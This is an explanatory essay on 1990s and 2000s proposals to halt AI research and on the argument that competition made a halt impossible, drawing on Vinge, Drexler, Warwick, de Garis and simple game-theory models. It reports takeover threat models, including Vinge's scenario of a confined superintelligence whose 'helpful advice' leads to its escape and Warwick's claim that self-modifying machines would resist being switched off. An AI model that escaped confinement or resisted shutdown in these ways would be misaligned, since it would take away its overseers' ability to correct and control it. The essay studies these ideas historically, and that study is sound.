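# Calls to halt AI research in the 1990s and 2000s, and the argument that economic incentives made a halt impossible

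## What was to be halted, and the economic argument against halting it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, learning from experience and solving problems. In the 1990s and 2000s a few scientists, engineers and writers warned that this work could end in an AI takeover, in which machines rather than people would effectively control humanity's future. Most of them had in mind a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

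The warning that intelligent machines might take over raised a question throughout the period: why not stop building them? A few people proposed halting at least some research, most prominently the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 called for researchers to give up dangerous lines of work. The more common reply was that nobody could stop, because firms and governments stood to gain too much by continuing. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that a ban would only affect who built the machines first. People still ask the question. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher reports that many students, once they grasp the danger, first ask "Why are we still building this?"

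### AI in the 1990s

No superintelligent machine existed in the 1990s, and the field that might one day build one was in a slump. During the 1980s companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation claimed that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Governments also spent money on AI. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American support for computing, federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

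The boom ended quickly. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh traces the collapse to costs that buyers had not expected. By 1989 Digital needed 59 technical staff just to maintain its expert systems, and few companies could afford that. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, abandoned its flagship project to build a driverless land vehicle. According to the National Research Council, the DARPA budget line that included basic AI research then fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. Haigh found in a later column, *Between the Booms*, that attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. The field's ambition had also shrunk. Rodney Brooks, who became head of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1997, remarked that nobody talked any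 more about replicating the full range of human intelligence.

AI still made money, mostly without public notice. Microsoft put it into the help assistant of Office 97, and from 1996 bank machines used a Bell Labs neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections) to read handwritten digits on checks. The number of AI-related patents that the United States issued each year grew from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the patent office had changed its rules on algorithms. Private firms held the great majority of these patents. None of these products had anything like general intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 before an enormous press audience, could only play chess.

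Forecasts of superintelligence therefore relied more on hardware than on what AI programs could do. They were usually based on Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A forecaster could estimate the computing power of a human brain and extend the trend to find the year when machines would match it. Vinge relied on the same steady progress in hardware, without naming the law, when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

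The weak point was the estimate of the brain's computing power. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, closing the smaller gap would take about 20 years and the larger about 66. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. Even once the hardware matched the brain, the software would still have to be written, which Vinge expected to involve many false starts.

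A halt in 1995 would have meant giving up useful, saleable work to prevent a machine that much of the field had stopped trying to build.

### Halts, pauses, slowdowns and narrower limits

People who want to "stop AI" can mean different things. A halt stops a line of research indefinitely, a pause stops it for a limited time, and a slowdown reduces its pace. Any of these can be unilateral, if one firm or country acts alone, or joint, if all capable parties act together.

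The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) formally define racing, pausing and pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one at every moment. Racing means developing at speed one, and pausing means developing at speed zero. A firm that pauses keeps its current capability and can resume at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate, *g*, which is slower than the rate at which a racing firm's capability grows. Pacing means holding the most capable system at or near the level that safety work can support.

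In the model, a pause gives safety work time to catch up with capability. If capability is a distance *D* ahead and safety work advances at speed *g*, catching up takes *D*/*g*. For example, if safety work moves at a quarter of racing speed and the leading firm's capability is one year of racing ahead of safety, the pause has to last four years. The danger persists during those years because existing systems stay in use. Some of it remains if the pause ends before safety catches up, and the pause gains nothing if nobody works on safety during it.

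A narrower option is to forbid only one kind of system. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because military and civilian uses look nearly alike and both spread through the whole economy. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone, because a project to build it would stand out from most civilian work and no economy would depend on it yet.

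That option was harder to use in the 1990s, when nobody could say which research led toward superintelligence. Neural networks are the basis of most systems now called AI, but according to Haigh's history, their revival took place largely outside the elite AI laboratories, often under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition. A ban on "AI research" as people understood it in 1990 could have stopped work on expert systems while missing neural networks.

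### The argument in steps

The economic argument is the claim that a halt is infeasible because each firm or state gains by continuing, whatever the others do. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More capable machines pay, in profits, saved labor or military strength.
2. Whoever stops loses ground to those who carry on.
3. No one can make everyone stop.
4. So the research continues, even if everyone would prefer that it stopped.

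This argument concerns what people can do and doesn't settle what they should want, so someone can accept every step and still dread the outcome, as several of its best-known proponents did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division in current debate. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often grant that states might be better off with a mutual one, but object that each state would have reason to break it.

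In the slump of the late 1980s, firms and agencies cut AI work sharply without any ban, because the returns had disappointed them. The incentive to continue therefore depends on the expectation that more capable machines will be profitable, and when that expectation weakens, it can become an incentive to cut back. But much AI work continued despite the loss of money and prestige. Universities went on teaching AI, companies went on patenting it, and researchers who could no longer sell expert systems sold the same idea as "business logic".

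The economic argument depends mostly on the claim that no one can make everyone stop. If the other two premises are true, they show only that a unilateral halt is costly. A joint halt removes that cost if the parties can rely on each other, and verification (checking that they are keeping the agreement) helps them do so. Anyone who uses the economic argument against a joint halt therefore has to show that verification or enforcement would fail.

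How hard that is to show depends on who is said to be racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. At least four versions of the argument were available in the 1990s, and they call for different remedies.

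In the simplest case, a company that stops AI research loses customers, investors and staff to a competitor that continues. A government can prevent this among domestic firms by making all of them stop at once, but they could still lose ground to foreign firms, so the objection becomes one about competition between states. States have no government above them, and a state that falls behind may lose wars as well as markets. Only a treaty could bind them all, and each would want proof that the others were complying.

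Consumer demand drives AI research even without any rivalry. By the end of the 1990s people could buy software that took dictation on a home computer, and a few years later millions owned robot vacuum cleaners. No buyer was asking for a superintelligence, and each improvement was attractive and harmless on its own, so a politician who wanted to forbid the next one would have had to explain to voters what was wrong with it.

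Another version of the argument concerns research that is cheap and hard to detect. Even if every government and large company agreed to stop, a small group with ordinary computers might carry on in private, and Moore's law would make its forbidden experiments cheaper each year. This argument was most plausible when university groups could do leading work on modest machines. It is weaker now because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a superintelligence project would need data centers so large that other states could easily see them being built. They add that better algorithms, or spreading the computation over many sites, could make such a project harder to detect.

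### Two firms and a shared danger

An example from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, shows how the argument works and where it can fail. Two firms, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The illustrative numbers show how much each firm values an outcome, with A's number first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

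Suppose A and B must each choose whether to pause or race. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute this structure to the advocates of racing, whom they oppose. They note that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures.

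So far the table leaves out the danger that prompted the question. Suppose that racing can cause a disaster that costs each firm 100, whoever caused it. The probability is 5% if one firm races and 5.5% if both do. The expected loss is then 5 points for each firm in the one case and 5.5 in the other, and the table changes:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −5, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −5 | −4.5, −4.5 |

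A now does better by pausing if B pauses (3 against 0), but still does better by racing if B races (−4.5 against −5), because the disaster then threatens A whatever it does and racing at least brings in some profit. The outcomes in which both firms pause or both race are therefore stable, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. Such a game is usually called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

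Which of the two outcomes the firms reach depends first on trust. With these numbers, pausing is the better choice for A if it puts the chance that B will pause above one in seven. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that the worse a race between states is compared with mutual restraint, the less reliable verification has to be. But more trust is needed when being the only one to stop is more harmful. If pausing alone brought a loss of 20 before counting the danger, instead of the 0 in the first table, A would need to be about 87% sure that B would pause. A state that fears military defeat is closer to this second case, so rivalry between states is the harder version of the argument to answer.

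The outcome also depends on how dangerous the firms believe racing is. If the risk from two racers stays a tenth higher than the risk from one, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 2%. Between 2% and 10%, both firms pausing and both firms racing are stable outcomes. Above 10%, each firm should pause even if the other races. If A believes the risk is 5% but B believes it is 1%, B will race whatever A does. A, knowing this, does best to race as well, so one firm's disbelief is enough to prevent a pause.

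The example also assumes, less obviously, that the second racer adds very little danger. It adds half a point of expected loss and gains a full point of profit. If two racers made disaster 10% likely instead of 5.5%, joining a race would be worse than staying out, and pausing would be the better choice in every case. Much of the disagreement about racing is over how much harm a firm adds by joining a race that others have already begun.

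More elaborate models show the same pattern. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and pacing are stable in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high, even with no government to enforce it. Secrecy works against restraint in their model because a firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from losing control of the machine is about 1.6 times the value of winning. A state would pause while its rival raced only if that harm were more than about 8.9 times the value of winning.

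Their model also includes a case that the two-firm table cannot show, in which it is rational for the leader to pause but the laggard takes the opportunity to race. They expect that adding more countries would shrink the range in which a moratorium is stable. Abraham and colleagues also warn that even where a pause would be stable, two countries can get stuck in a race because neither gains by pausing alone, though both would gain by pausing together.

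The economic argument therefore holds when firms believe the danger is small, but it can fail when they believe it is large. It was also stronger in the 1990s because the danger seemed distant. Vinge placed superhuman intelligence between 12 and 37 years ahead, while the profits from the next product were a year or two off. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year values a loss 20 years away at about 15% of its full amount. In the two-firm example, this reduces the expected loss from 5 points to about 0.7, so racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does, even for a firm that fully believes the warning.

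## Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that a ban only decides who gets there first

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge presented a paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He also explained, in a single paragraph, why he thought no one could prevent this.

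### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones, after which people's existing models of the future stop working. He had used the word in print since at least January 1983, when he wrote in the magazine Omni and compared the change to the center of a black hole, according to the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction.

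Vinge expected the change to be fast because progress would no longer depend on human thinking. More intelligent minds would do research more quickly, and they could design still more intelligent minds in even less time. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge doubted that it would be docile, and thought it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

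Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: AI programs, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A halt to AI research alone would have left the other three open. In comments he added to the paper in 2003, Vinge still thought it reasonable to forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030.

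Vinge did not treat the Singularity as certain. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) pressed him on his claims in an online debate, collected in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. His second most likely outcome was that there would be no Singularity because programmers would never learn to manage very complex software. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, added that a catastrophe might come first, but neither of his lists of possible outcomes includes a decision by people to stop.

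### Why he thought a ban would fail

Vinge starts with ordinary automation, arguing that every advance gives its owner a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic. A manufacturer can cut its costs, an army can react faster, and a film studio can produce effects that its rivals can't.

If one country outlaws the next improvement, or one profession adopts a custom against it, those who obey lose the advantage while everyone else can still have it. Vinge therefore argued that forbidding such improvements "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also held that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

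In the same paper, Vinge also expected the event that set off the Singularity to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. This strengthens his argument, because if nobody can recognize the last safe step, firms can't collect the profits up to that point and then stop. A ban would have to start earlier and cover harmless products that people want.

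Vinge gave little evidence for his argument. The only ban he mentioned is a fictional one from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which the law forbids anyone to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

### Competition against safety rules

Vinge again argued from competition, this time against the hope that people could build superhuman machines and keep them under control. He found that hope in the engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which he understood to say that people could confine such machines, physically or by rules, and examine their results safely.

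Vinge thought physical confinement could not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters.

The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competing buyers and builders would favor the more dangerous version. Even this milder measure would therefore face the same competitive pressure as a ban.

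This second argument assumes that safety rules greatly reduce a machine's ability and that people will choose ability over safety. Vinge's own account makes the second assumption doubtful. If an unrestricted machine would be nobody's tool, a builder who drops the rules to win customers is also in danger. Competition would push builders toward the dangerous machine only if they underrate that danger, or if the profits arrive well before the harm. Both are possible, but Vinge argued for neither. A government could also require the same rules of every domestic builder, which would leave only foreign competition.

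### What he recommended instead

Vinge argued that people could neither prevent nor confine the Singularity, and he compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He thought people could still make a better outcome more likely by choosing the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

Vinge mainly suggested intelligence amplification, using computers to make people more capable instead of building separate artificial minds. He proposed tournaments for teams of human and computer chess players, software that helps groups work together, and wider use of the internet, which he thought people vastly underestimated. He expected this to be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He did not ask for any cut in AI funding.

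Vinge's proposal to pursue intelligence amplification fits his view of incentives. Companies were already spending heavily on better interfaces because they were profitable, so nobody would have to give anything up. This also helps the proposal avoid the objection that if competition defeats safety rules, it should defeat any careful choice of initial conditions that slows a builder down too. A safer path can survive only if it is faster or more profitable, and Vinge believed intelligence amplification might be.

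Vinge was much less sure that amplifying human intelligence was safer. One of his reviewers warned that it could create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge noted that amplified humans would carry an evolved taste for deadly competition that a newly designed machine might lack. By 2005 he had a clearer reason for preferring amplification, which was that researchers whose own minds were improving might keep up with events and retain some control. He again said there were very good arguments that banning research was futile, but did not give them, and added that nobody could ban secret military work on amplification.

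### Drexler's survey of ways to stop

Drexler had made such arguments seven years before Vinge's paper. *Engines of Creation* is mainly about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler feared that runaway copies could destroy the living world, and that an oppressive state could use assemblers or advanced AI to conquer everyone else. In a chapter on strategy, he asked how people might stop the race toward both technologies.

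Vinge argued that if some researchers refused to do the work, others would do it. If citizens won a ban in their own country or alliance, it would only let a more repressive state take the lead. He contrasted this with giving up nuclear weapons, which leaves a country able to resist an occupier because bombs can destroy territory but can't govern it. Assemblers and AI, he argued, could be used to rule or exterminate a population, so a country that gave them up alone would have no such defense.

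He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was "more promising" but saw two obstacles. First, AI is harder to define than nuclear weapons, which require rare isotopes. Ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps with no natural stopping point, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits, so negotiators would struggle to agree on where to draw the line. Second, a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for reactors, but dangerous assemblers would be microscopic and AI software has no physical form, so no one could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough. He concluded that a worldwide ban would be almost impossible to negotiate and enforce.

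The only remaining option was force, which would require one power to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons, then give up the technology itself and watch the whole world forever. Drexler did not think anyone could trust a conqueror to do that.

He also considered having the democracies and the Soviet bloc develop the technologies together. He argued that joint projects had proved at least as easy as arms control, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. But equal strength would not make either side safe if one could disarm the other by striking first. He preferred that the democracies keep a large enough lead to proceed cautiously. They would use the time to build "active shields", automated defenses that work somewhat like an immune system. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, objected that such shields would themselves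 be too dangerous.

### Whether a joint ban is impossible

Vinge showed that a partial ban would not prevent the Singularity, because the machine still gets built if one capable party continues. He also claimed that work would continue even if every government feared the result, but he gave no separate argument for this. If every government forbids the work, the "someone else" who gets there first must be a government that cheats or a private group that escapes detection. Whether either could succeed depends on how well inspectors can find them, which Vinge did not discuss.

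Universal fear also changes the incentives. Racing would no longer always be the better choice for governments in deadly fear, just as it is not for the firms in the two-firm example that believe the danger is large. Vinge assumed the advantage of the next advance would outweigh any amount of fear.

Drexler's two obstacles are better support for the conclusion, but they depend on facts that can change. He thought inspection could work for nuclear weapons because reactors and weapons systems are fairly large. With the conspicuous data centers that Katzke and Futerman describe, AI is closer to his nuclear case than to his example of a hacker in a basement. Drexler also remarked that verifying an arms control agreement would require inspection as close as the most thorough cooperation. He meant this as an argument for joint development, but it also supports a ban, because states willing to open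 their laboratories to build the technology together could open them to prove that they were not building it.

Others who expected an arms race did not call restraint impossible. The physicist Mark Gubrud, in a paper on the military uses of nanotechnology in the Foresight Institute's archives, wrote that states could combine arms control with verification, though he warned that this would take unprecedented cooperation and could easily collapse. The historian Michael Bess similarly argues in *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020) that humanity should keep postponing strong AI until its builders can guarantee that it is safe, but that the historical record gives little reason to expect that it will. Unlike Vinge's stronger claim, these views leave a reason to work for a joint halt while preparing for its failure.

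Believing the stronger claim can also help make it true, because a state that thinks its rivals will never stop has less reason to stop. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies to Vinge, the writer Damien Broderick quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's complaint that treating the Singularity as destiny makes many people feel helpless.

### How much time a partial ban would buy

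A ban that can't prevent an outcome may still delay it, and Vinge did not estimate by how much. Suppose 20 years of work remain and the countries adopting a ban do half the world's research. If progress is proportional to effort, the other countries need 40 years to finish. If halving the effort slows progress by only 30%, because many researchers duplicate each other's work, they need about 29 years. If the researchers simply move abroad, the ban causes almost no delay.

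How much a ban matters also depends on what is holding AI back. A ban on AI research that leaves chipmakers alone has little effect while everyone is waiting for faster computers, but more afterward, while programmers are still working out the software.

Vinge's later reasoning implies that a delay could be valuable. In the 2003 comments, he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or more. People could plan for a soft takeoff and experiment along the way. The most nightmarish case he could imagine was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states. If one state stopped, the race would end, but the other would have the lead.

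The danger of letting a rival lead depends on whether anyone can control the machine. Drexler thought a state could use AI to rule others, so who built it first mattered a great deal to him. If Vinge was right that the machine would not be anyone's tool, the winner gains little that lasts, and a country that stops alone mainly gives up the profits and military strength from the earlier steps. Vinge's pessimism about control therefore weakens his case against a partial ban.

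Molecular manufacturing, the use of molecular machines to make products with atomic precision, later provided a small test of Vinge's argument. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, recalls that it became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. The organizers of a multibillion-dollar federal nanotechnology program, launched in 2001, refused to fund it or invite speakers on it, partly to calm public fears of runaway machines. Vinge had said that customs of this kind would only hand the technology to someone else. Europe and Asia had similar programs and similar skill, yet in 2006 Drexler was still describing molecular manufacturing as a future technology. The case is weak evidence against Vinge, because the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley and other critics thought the machines were impossible, and rivals have little reason to race for something they don't expect to work.

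## Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis, who warned of takeover and kept building

Unlike Vernor Vinge, Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis did laboratory research on AI. Warwick was professor of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in people and machines, at the University of Reading in England. His group built small wheeled robots that learned from experience. De Garis, an Australian, led a team in Kyoto that was trying to build an artificial brain out of electronic neurons. In the 1990s both men warned the public that research like theirs could end in an AI takeover, but they continued their work.

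### Warwick's account of how people lose control

In September 1995 Warwick told a meeting of the British Association, which promotes science to the public, that intelligent machines could begin to take over the planet by the end of the 21st century. Connor (1995) reported the speech for The Independent in *Machines 'could take over planet'*. Warwick soon brought the date forward. The 1998 edition of his book on the subject has a chapter set in 2050, and Fehlinger (1999) copied parts of it to a mailing list. In the chapter, machines keep human laborers in camps, work them for almost 16 hours a day from the age of 12, and incinerate them when they wear out, usually before they are 30.

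The book first appeared in March 1997 as *March of the Machines*. It argues that people get into this position first because automation is profitable, so firms hand more and more decisions to machines. Arms races likewise push armies toward weapons that act without human orders. Warwick added that some machines able to modify themselves would develop a "will to survive" and resist anyone who tried to turn them off. He considered a takeover all but inevitable.

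Warwick (1997) made the military part of the argument in a newspaper article, *Come in humans, your time is up*, published the day after the book came out. He asked readers to imagine a defense system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless planes, without human action. An intelligent system of this kind might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had one too. The side with the more intelligent system would win, so each side would have a reason to improve its own.

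Warwick expected readers to object that people can always switch a machine off. He replied that a country would be very vulnerable if it switched off its defenses, and that nobody could switch off the Internet because it was too big and people depended on it too much. He thought people would eventually lose control of the Internet altogether as they gave it more intelligence.

Unlike competition, dependence makes switching machines off disruptive even for a country with no rivals. But a halt to research requires less than switching off, because existing machines can stay in use while work on their successors stops. The Internet example therefore does not show that a halt was impossible in 1997, but it suggests that a halt would become more disruptive with every year of delay, as people came to rely on each new generation of machines and to expect the next.

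The arms race is a better argument against a halt by one country, but it also gives both sides a reason to agree on limits. If each side's system might fire first, both systems endanger both sides, much as the two firms share the risk of a disaster. Warwick seems to have seen this, since his book, according to the publisher's description, proposed an urgent "anti-proliferation treaty".

### A London brainstorm on preventing machine rule

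In April 1998 Warwick introduced a session at the Institute for Social Inventions in London on how to stop machines from enslaving humans. Spudboy100 (2002), a pseudonymous contributor to a mailing list, reposted an account of it from the Global Ideas Bank, a website that collected proposals. Warwick said that computers and robots were already as intelligent as ants, and that within 20 years they would have far more computing power than the human brain. He expected people to become slaves within the lifetime of his listeners' children. The account describes the race to develop AI as "very difficult to halt".

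The participants agreed to suspend disbelief and welcome wild ideas. One suggestion was a peace treaty giving the robots their own planet, perhaps the moon, or else everything underground, since they might not need daylight. Another was to train a James Bond-style team to destroy robots at the first sign of hostility. Someone also proposed "Computer Free Zones", places that did not depend on computers and would gradually grow.

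None of the suggestions in the published sample would have stopped the research, and the only treaty suggested was one with the robots. The computer-free zones came closest to answering Warwick, because people who can live without computers are able to switch them off. But a whole town without computers would have lost business to its neighbors, so the economic argument against a halt applies on this smaller scale too. A hospital or power company can get the same kind of protection at much lower cost by keeping the ability to run by hand.

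### Warwick's critics

John Durant, reviewing the book for the New Statesman in April 1997, wondered why Warwick continued his research if he was right about robots ruling the world. Durant did not think Warwick was right. He wrote that computers were expressions of human power, because people used them and not the other way around. He also objected to Warwick's claim that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match, after showing him in the first game who was the better player.

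In a 2000 response in the journal Human Physiology, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva called Warwick's predictions "grossly exaggerated". They saw machines as artificial organs that extend what people can do. They argued that builders would give AI human goals, that a few machines going wrong would be no worse than the occasional human maniac, and that people could fight rebellious machines with other machines.

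In a review of the revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, for the journal Kybernetes, Andrew (1999) used the same idea but took the warning more seriously. He pointed out that a breakaway group of machines would face people aided by loyal machines, which he thought made a takeover less likely. The comparison with maniacs is weaker, because human maniacs are rare and mostly act alone. Thousands of copies of one program would share any flaw in it, so the loyal machines might fail at the same time as the breakaway group.

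Andrew worried more about disasters that could happen without machines rebelling. People might play down the harmful side effects of machines because the short-term benefits were attractive, as he thought they had with cars. They might also come to rely on machines that later failed because of an unforeseen bug, a worry close to Warwick's point about dependence.

In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Blay Whitby (2000) of the University of Sussex accused Warwick and de Garis of confusing what is possible with what is inevitable. He noted that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies, so greater intelligence would not automatically bring machines to power. One of his main objections was the lack of a motive. Gaining power over people would take robots a great deal of effort, and he saw no reason why they would make it.

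Warwick later described an accident that bears on this objection. *Professor Kevin Warwick* (Abram, 2019), an interview, records his story of a robot that students at Reading built to run a half marathon. It was designed to stay two metres behind an infrared transmitter on Warwick's belt. During the run it detected the sun, which also gives off infrared light, sped toward it and crashed at the side of the road. The robot was following its instructions, which did not quite match what the students had intended, and had no wish to escape. A more powerful machine could do serious harm in the same way, though a single accident like this is far from the rule over humanity that Warwick predicted.

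Whitby thought people would avoid a takeover by making sensible choices. Elsewhere in *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, he recommended fail-safe mechanisms and leaving final decisions to humans. He thought most people in power had good sense, so he saw no reason why engineers, companies and governments would not adopt these safeguards. This does not answer Vinge or Warwick, who both thought competition would penalize anyone who kept them. A general who insists on approving every missile launch is slower than one who doesn't. Whitby showed that a takeover depends on human decisions, but not that firms and armies could make sensible ones without losing to their rivals.

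In December 2000, Britain's oldest and largest AI society joined the argument because Warwick was about to give the Royal Institution's Christmas lectures for children. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) wrote for the society's committee that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's views. He called Warwick a "computologer", someone who exploits computer science to predict the future as astrologers exploit astronomy. The committee did not want to silence Warwick, but said its members avoided long-term predictions about AI and worked on automating particular tasks.

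The committee had good reason to distrust Warwick's dates. According to the publisher's description of his 1997 book, robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. But a profession that declines to discuss the long term leaves the question of a halt to outsiders, or to colleagues who seek publicity. Whitby had a further reason to dispute such predictions. He wrote that people had used them to argue for legally limiting or banning AI research, and he wanted to prevent unwarranted restrictions.

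### Merging with the machines

Warwick answered Durant's question by presenting some of his own research as the remedy. In his 1995 speech he had said that people would fall behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains". If intelligence decides who rules, people can stay in charge by adding machine intelligence to their own. By 2000 he was calling this humanity's only hope, according to *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of his next book.

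In August 1998, as an experiment on himself, Warwick had his doctor put a glass capsule about an inch long into his left arm. A chip inside identified him to the computer in his department's building, which opened doors and switched on lights for him. Colton's committee objected that a badge on his shirt would have done the same. Salon's 1999 profile *Professor cyborg* quotes Warwick as saying that people had to connect machine intelligence to the human brain in "a race against time".

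In 2002 surgeons placed an array of 100 tiny electrodes in the nerves of Warwick's arm. From New York, he used his nerve signals to control a robot hand in Reading, and he could tell how hard it was gripping by the pulses sent back from its fingertips. His wife then had two electrodes put into her arm, and when she closed her hand he felt a pulse.

Merging with machines, like the intelligence amplification that Vinge recommended, requires nobody to give anything up. But Warwick told Salon that a person linked to a computer becomes "something different", whose values and judgment will change. If so, people who merge to keep human values in control may lose those values. The technology could also add to the arms race he feared. In 2019 he observed that a soldier with such an implant could stay at home while a tank served as part of his body.

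Seventeen years after his own experiment, Warwick knew of no others that aimed to enhance healthy people. He told Abram that five or six paralyzed people had since received the same type of implant as therapy, to move a cursor or a robot hand. Doctors and patients had an immediate use for the therapy, but few people wanted surgery to keep up with a machine that did not yet exist. That summer, Warwick still predicted that either people would link their brains to AI or AI would act against them through a network that nobody could switch off.

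### De Garis's Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989, before Vinge gave his paper, de Garis (1990) asked whether anyone could stop AI. He used the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than humans. He thought that only a world state could enforce a worldwide ban, and that one was unlikely to form in the 20 to 50 years available. Military powers would argue that they could not stop because the other side might build smarter robot soldiers. Vinge gave up at this point, but de Garis thought the danger was itself a strong reason to create at least a skeleton world government, and that this might be less naive than it sounded.

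De Garis then asked whether a ban or moratorium should last forever if governments did agree on one. He expected people to disagree violently about this. Those he called Cosmists would want to build artilects, as the next stage of evolution and almost as a religious duty. Terrans would oppose building them, because nobody could be sure that artilects would not exterminate humanity. He later added a third group, Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

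Warwick's remedy would put him among the Cyborgs, and de Garis thought it naive. In *The Artilect War*, a book manuscript, de Garis (2001) objected that merging could prevent conflict only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of sugar could in principle hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a human brain. In his view, someone who added such a grain to their head would be an artilect in human disguise, and Terrans would fear them as much as any other artilect.

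In 1990 de Garis suggested that Cosmists might move to a distant planet, away from the Terrans, and build their machines there, although Terrans might worry that the artilects would come back. By 1997 he no longer expected this to prevent conflict. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarized a Wired interview in which he predicted that Terrans would pursue the Cosmists into space to destroy them.

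### The chip maker, the household robot and the soldier

The 2001 manuscript contains de Garis's most detailed version of the economic argument. He begins with a chip manufacturer whose competitor releases a 30% faster chip six months earlier. He says the manufacturer will probably go out of business because everyone wants a faster computer.

This example implies that a chip maker could ruin itself by pausing alone for only about a year. De Garis took chip performance to double every year or two, and at that rate a 30% gain takes between four and a half and nine months. With its six-month head start added, the rival is about 11 to 15 months ahead of the ruined company. The example is not an argument against a joint pause.

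De Garis next describes millions of people buying robots that clean, teach or keep them company. A few years later, new models talk better and understand more, so people scrap their old robots and buy new ones, as they did with personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

De Garis expected that by then the industry would also have political power, with products based on artificial brains forming the foundation of the world economy and millions of people earning their living from them. He predicted that the heads of these companies would not give up their life's work to calm the public, but would make the robots look "warm and fuzzy" and avoid talking about how intelligent later models could become. He based this partly on the executives he had met at the World Economic Forum in Davos, whose egos had impressed him.

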